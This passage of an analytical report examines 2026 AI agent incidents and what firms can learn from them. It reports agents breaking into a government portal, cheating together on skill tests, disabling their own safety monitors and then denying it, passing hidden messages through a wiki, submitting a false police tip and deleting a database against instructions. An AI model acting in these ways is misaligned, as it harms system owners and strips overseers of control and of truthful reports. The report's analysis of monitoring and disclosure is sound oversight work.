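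Most of the criticism concerned timing, and Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Albanese faulted the company's response. The delays were long at each stage:

| Stage | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
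| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, where staff noticed the message about a day and a half later. OpenAI could have avoided the 29-day delay in notification with a rule requiring someone to tell the owner of an affected system within, say, 72 hours. The 54 days before detection are harder to eliminate, because a reporting rule applies only after someone notices the breach.

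OpenAI has had a wider problem noticing when its agents misbehave. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that for weeks in the spring the company's staff did not notice that a group of AI models was working together to cheat on tests of their cybersecurity skills. The agents later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that breach, OpenAI said it had begun to monitor its agents' written reasoning, tools and actions more closely (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June.

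On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents, while doing internal coding work earlier that month, had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe. OpenAI disclosed them within about two and a half weeks, much faster than it reported the Medicare breach.

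The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents did this because they followed their instructions too zealously or because they tended to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions should help if the agents were too zealous, but won't help much if they tend to evade monitoring. In that case, the firm has to put the monitoring settings out of their reach. A firm that can't tell which explanation is right would be safer preparing for the second.

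The same mistake is easy to imagine at the bakery's bank. A manager tells a coding agent to clear the refund backlog by Friday, and the agent does so by raising the £50 limit. The manager never meant to allow that and may not have the right to change the limit. Everyone at the bank would understand this without being told, so nobody would think to write it down.

### Anthropic's web incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour by its model Claude on real websites. The company sorts the cases into four kinds: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local government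 agencies.

Anthropic's staff had set the tasks, and the websites' owners had the right to decide who used their servers and forms, but the tests gave Claude a working connection to the live web. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal and considers the cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported over the summer. However, the Philadelphia police, who received a false tip from Claude about unsolved murders through a web form, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

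Anthropic notified each of the agencies involved and briefed the White House. It also cut web access from all its internal tests, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). This will stop further accidents of this kind, but Anthropic will learn less from these tests about how an agent behaves on the web. The company had earlier described a less drastic response to the summer's incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Software detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

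### Five kinds of failure

Most of the incidents involve at least one of five failures, and several involve two or three:

| Failure | Clearest case | What happened | Also in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions | Amazon, December 2025 | An agent could use an engineer's overly broad access | Replit |
| Unclear instructions | OpenAI, October 2026 | Agents took routine instructions as permission | Possibly Anthropic's web tests |
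| Nominal review | Deloitte Australia | Reviewers passed references that a quick search would have exposed | Amazon, March 2026, if the engineer didn't check the advice |
| No stop authority | Knight Capital | Staff had no procedure for halting the trades | Zillow, if the reports are right |
| Late reporting | OpenAI, Medicare portal | OpenAI emailed the portal's owner 83 days after the breach | Anthropic's false police tip |

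It is fairer to blame an incident on excess permissions only when the software had access its job didn't need. Otherwise the label is easy to apply to any incident with hindsight, because software can't do damage without some kind of access. Replit's agent needed a database to develop the app, but it didn't need the live one. Knight's software had to be able to trade, but it had no working cap on how much.

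People blame unclear instructions too often. Lemkin's instructions were clear, and the agent broke them anyway. Clearer wording would have helped only if the agent had misread the instructions, and an outsider can't establish that it did in any of these cases. A firm can, however, establish in an afternoon what its agent had access to.

Late reporting can prolong the damage from an incident and keep others from preparing. If an OpenAI agent could use the flaw in the Medicare portal in June, criminals probably could too until September.

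Air Canada's case doesn't fit the table because it was an ordinary error in delegated work. The chatbot was supposed to answer questions about fares without needing approval for each answer, and one answer was wrong. A firm would deal with this as a bank deals with a faulty model, by testing the answers against the fare rules before launch and sampling them afterwards.

After their incidents, Replit and Anthropic restricted what their agents could reach, and Amazon required a second person for any change to a live system. None of the three relied mainly on telling staff to be more careful. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* likewise treats Amazon's March outages as a lesson in managing risk across an enterprise. That reading doesn't depend on how much the AI was at fault.

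### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Public incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they provide neither the total number of failures nor the number of chances to fail. The count of failures is incomplete because firms choose most of what the public learns. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 24 examples from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show that Anthropic's agents are more dangerous than OpenAI's, or that an AI developer that publishes nothing is safe. METR warns that it can't rule out "much more severe incidents" that companies did not report or did not catch.

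Some incidents become public only because an outsider finds them. In September, outside researchers described how OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI had not disclosed this, though the researchers think it probably knew, because the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to the company viewed the site (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has since said that no clear industry standard exists for reporting unexpected behaviour that falls short of a conventional security breach, and that it is developing a disclosure framework, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. An ordinary company has even less reason to report an incident in which its agent deletes the company's files.

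Even firms that look for incidents can miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan, of about 141,000 records of test runs, found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company later discovered that the scan had left out a set of runs containing a fourth case, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Few employers could search their records on that scale, and many don't keep records detailed enough to search.

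The rate from the same search depends heavily on which runs are counted. Three cases in 141,000 runs is one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but most of those runs gave the model little chance to break into anything. Neither figure applies to a refund agent, which has different opportunities to do harm and has them in almost every conversation.

A controlled test can measure how often an AI system takes unsanctioned actions because the tester knows the number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 model took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The conditions were also unusual, because the institute had asked the model to retrieve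 protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. The result shows a bank that such behaviour is possible, but not how often to expect it from an agent that drafts loan contracts.

Incident databases can also present a disputed report as fact. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that Kiro made "unauthorized changes" that led to at least two AWS outages. The entry mentions Amazon's explanation but treats the agent's actions as central. A researcher who counted such entries would record two AI failures at AWS, but Amazon admits one outage and attributes it to human error.

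The public record probably also over-represents failures that are easy to see and write about, such as a deleted database, a crashed shop or a fake reference. If a refund agent wrongly refused £30 to each of 3,000 customers, they would lose £90,000 in total, but most would grumble and move on, and no journalist would hear of it. The cases in the news therefore can't show that coding agents are riskier than customer service agents, or that sudden failures cost firms more than slow ones.

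A firm can calculate an incident rate for its own agents because it knows how many actions they took and how many were incidents. At the bakery's bank, 310 of 120,000 refunds exceeded the limit without approval, a rate of about one in 390. The bank could do the same for the agent's blocked attempts and, by re-examining a random sample, for its refusals. It would have to start again after changing the agent's model, instructions or permissions, because the old rates would be for a different configuration.
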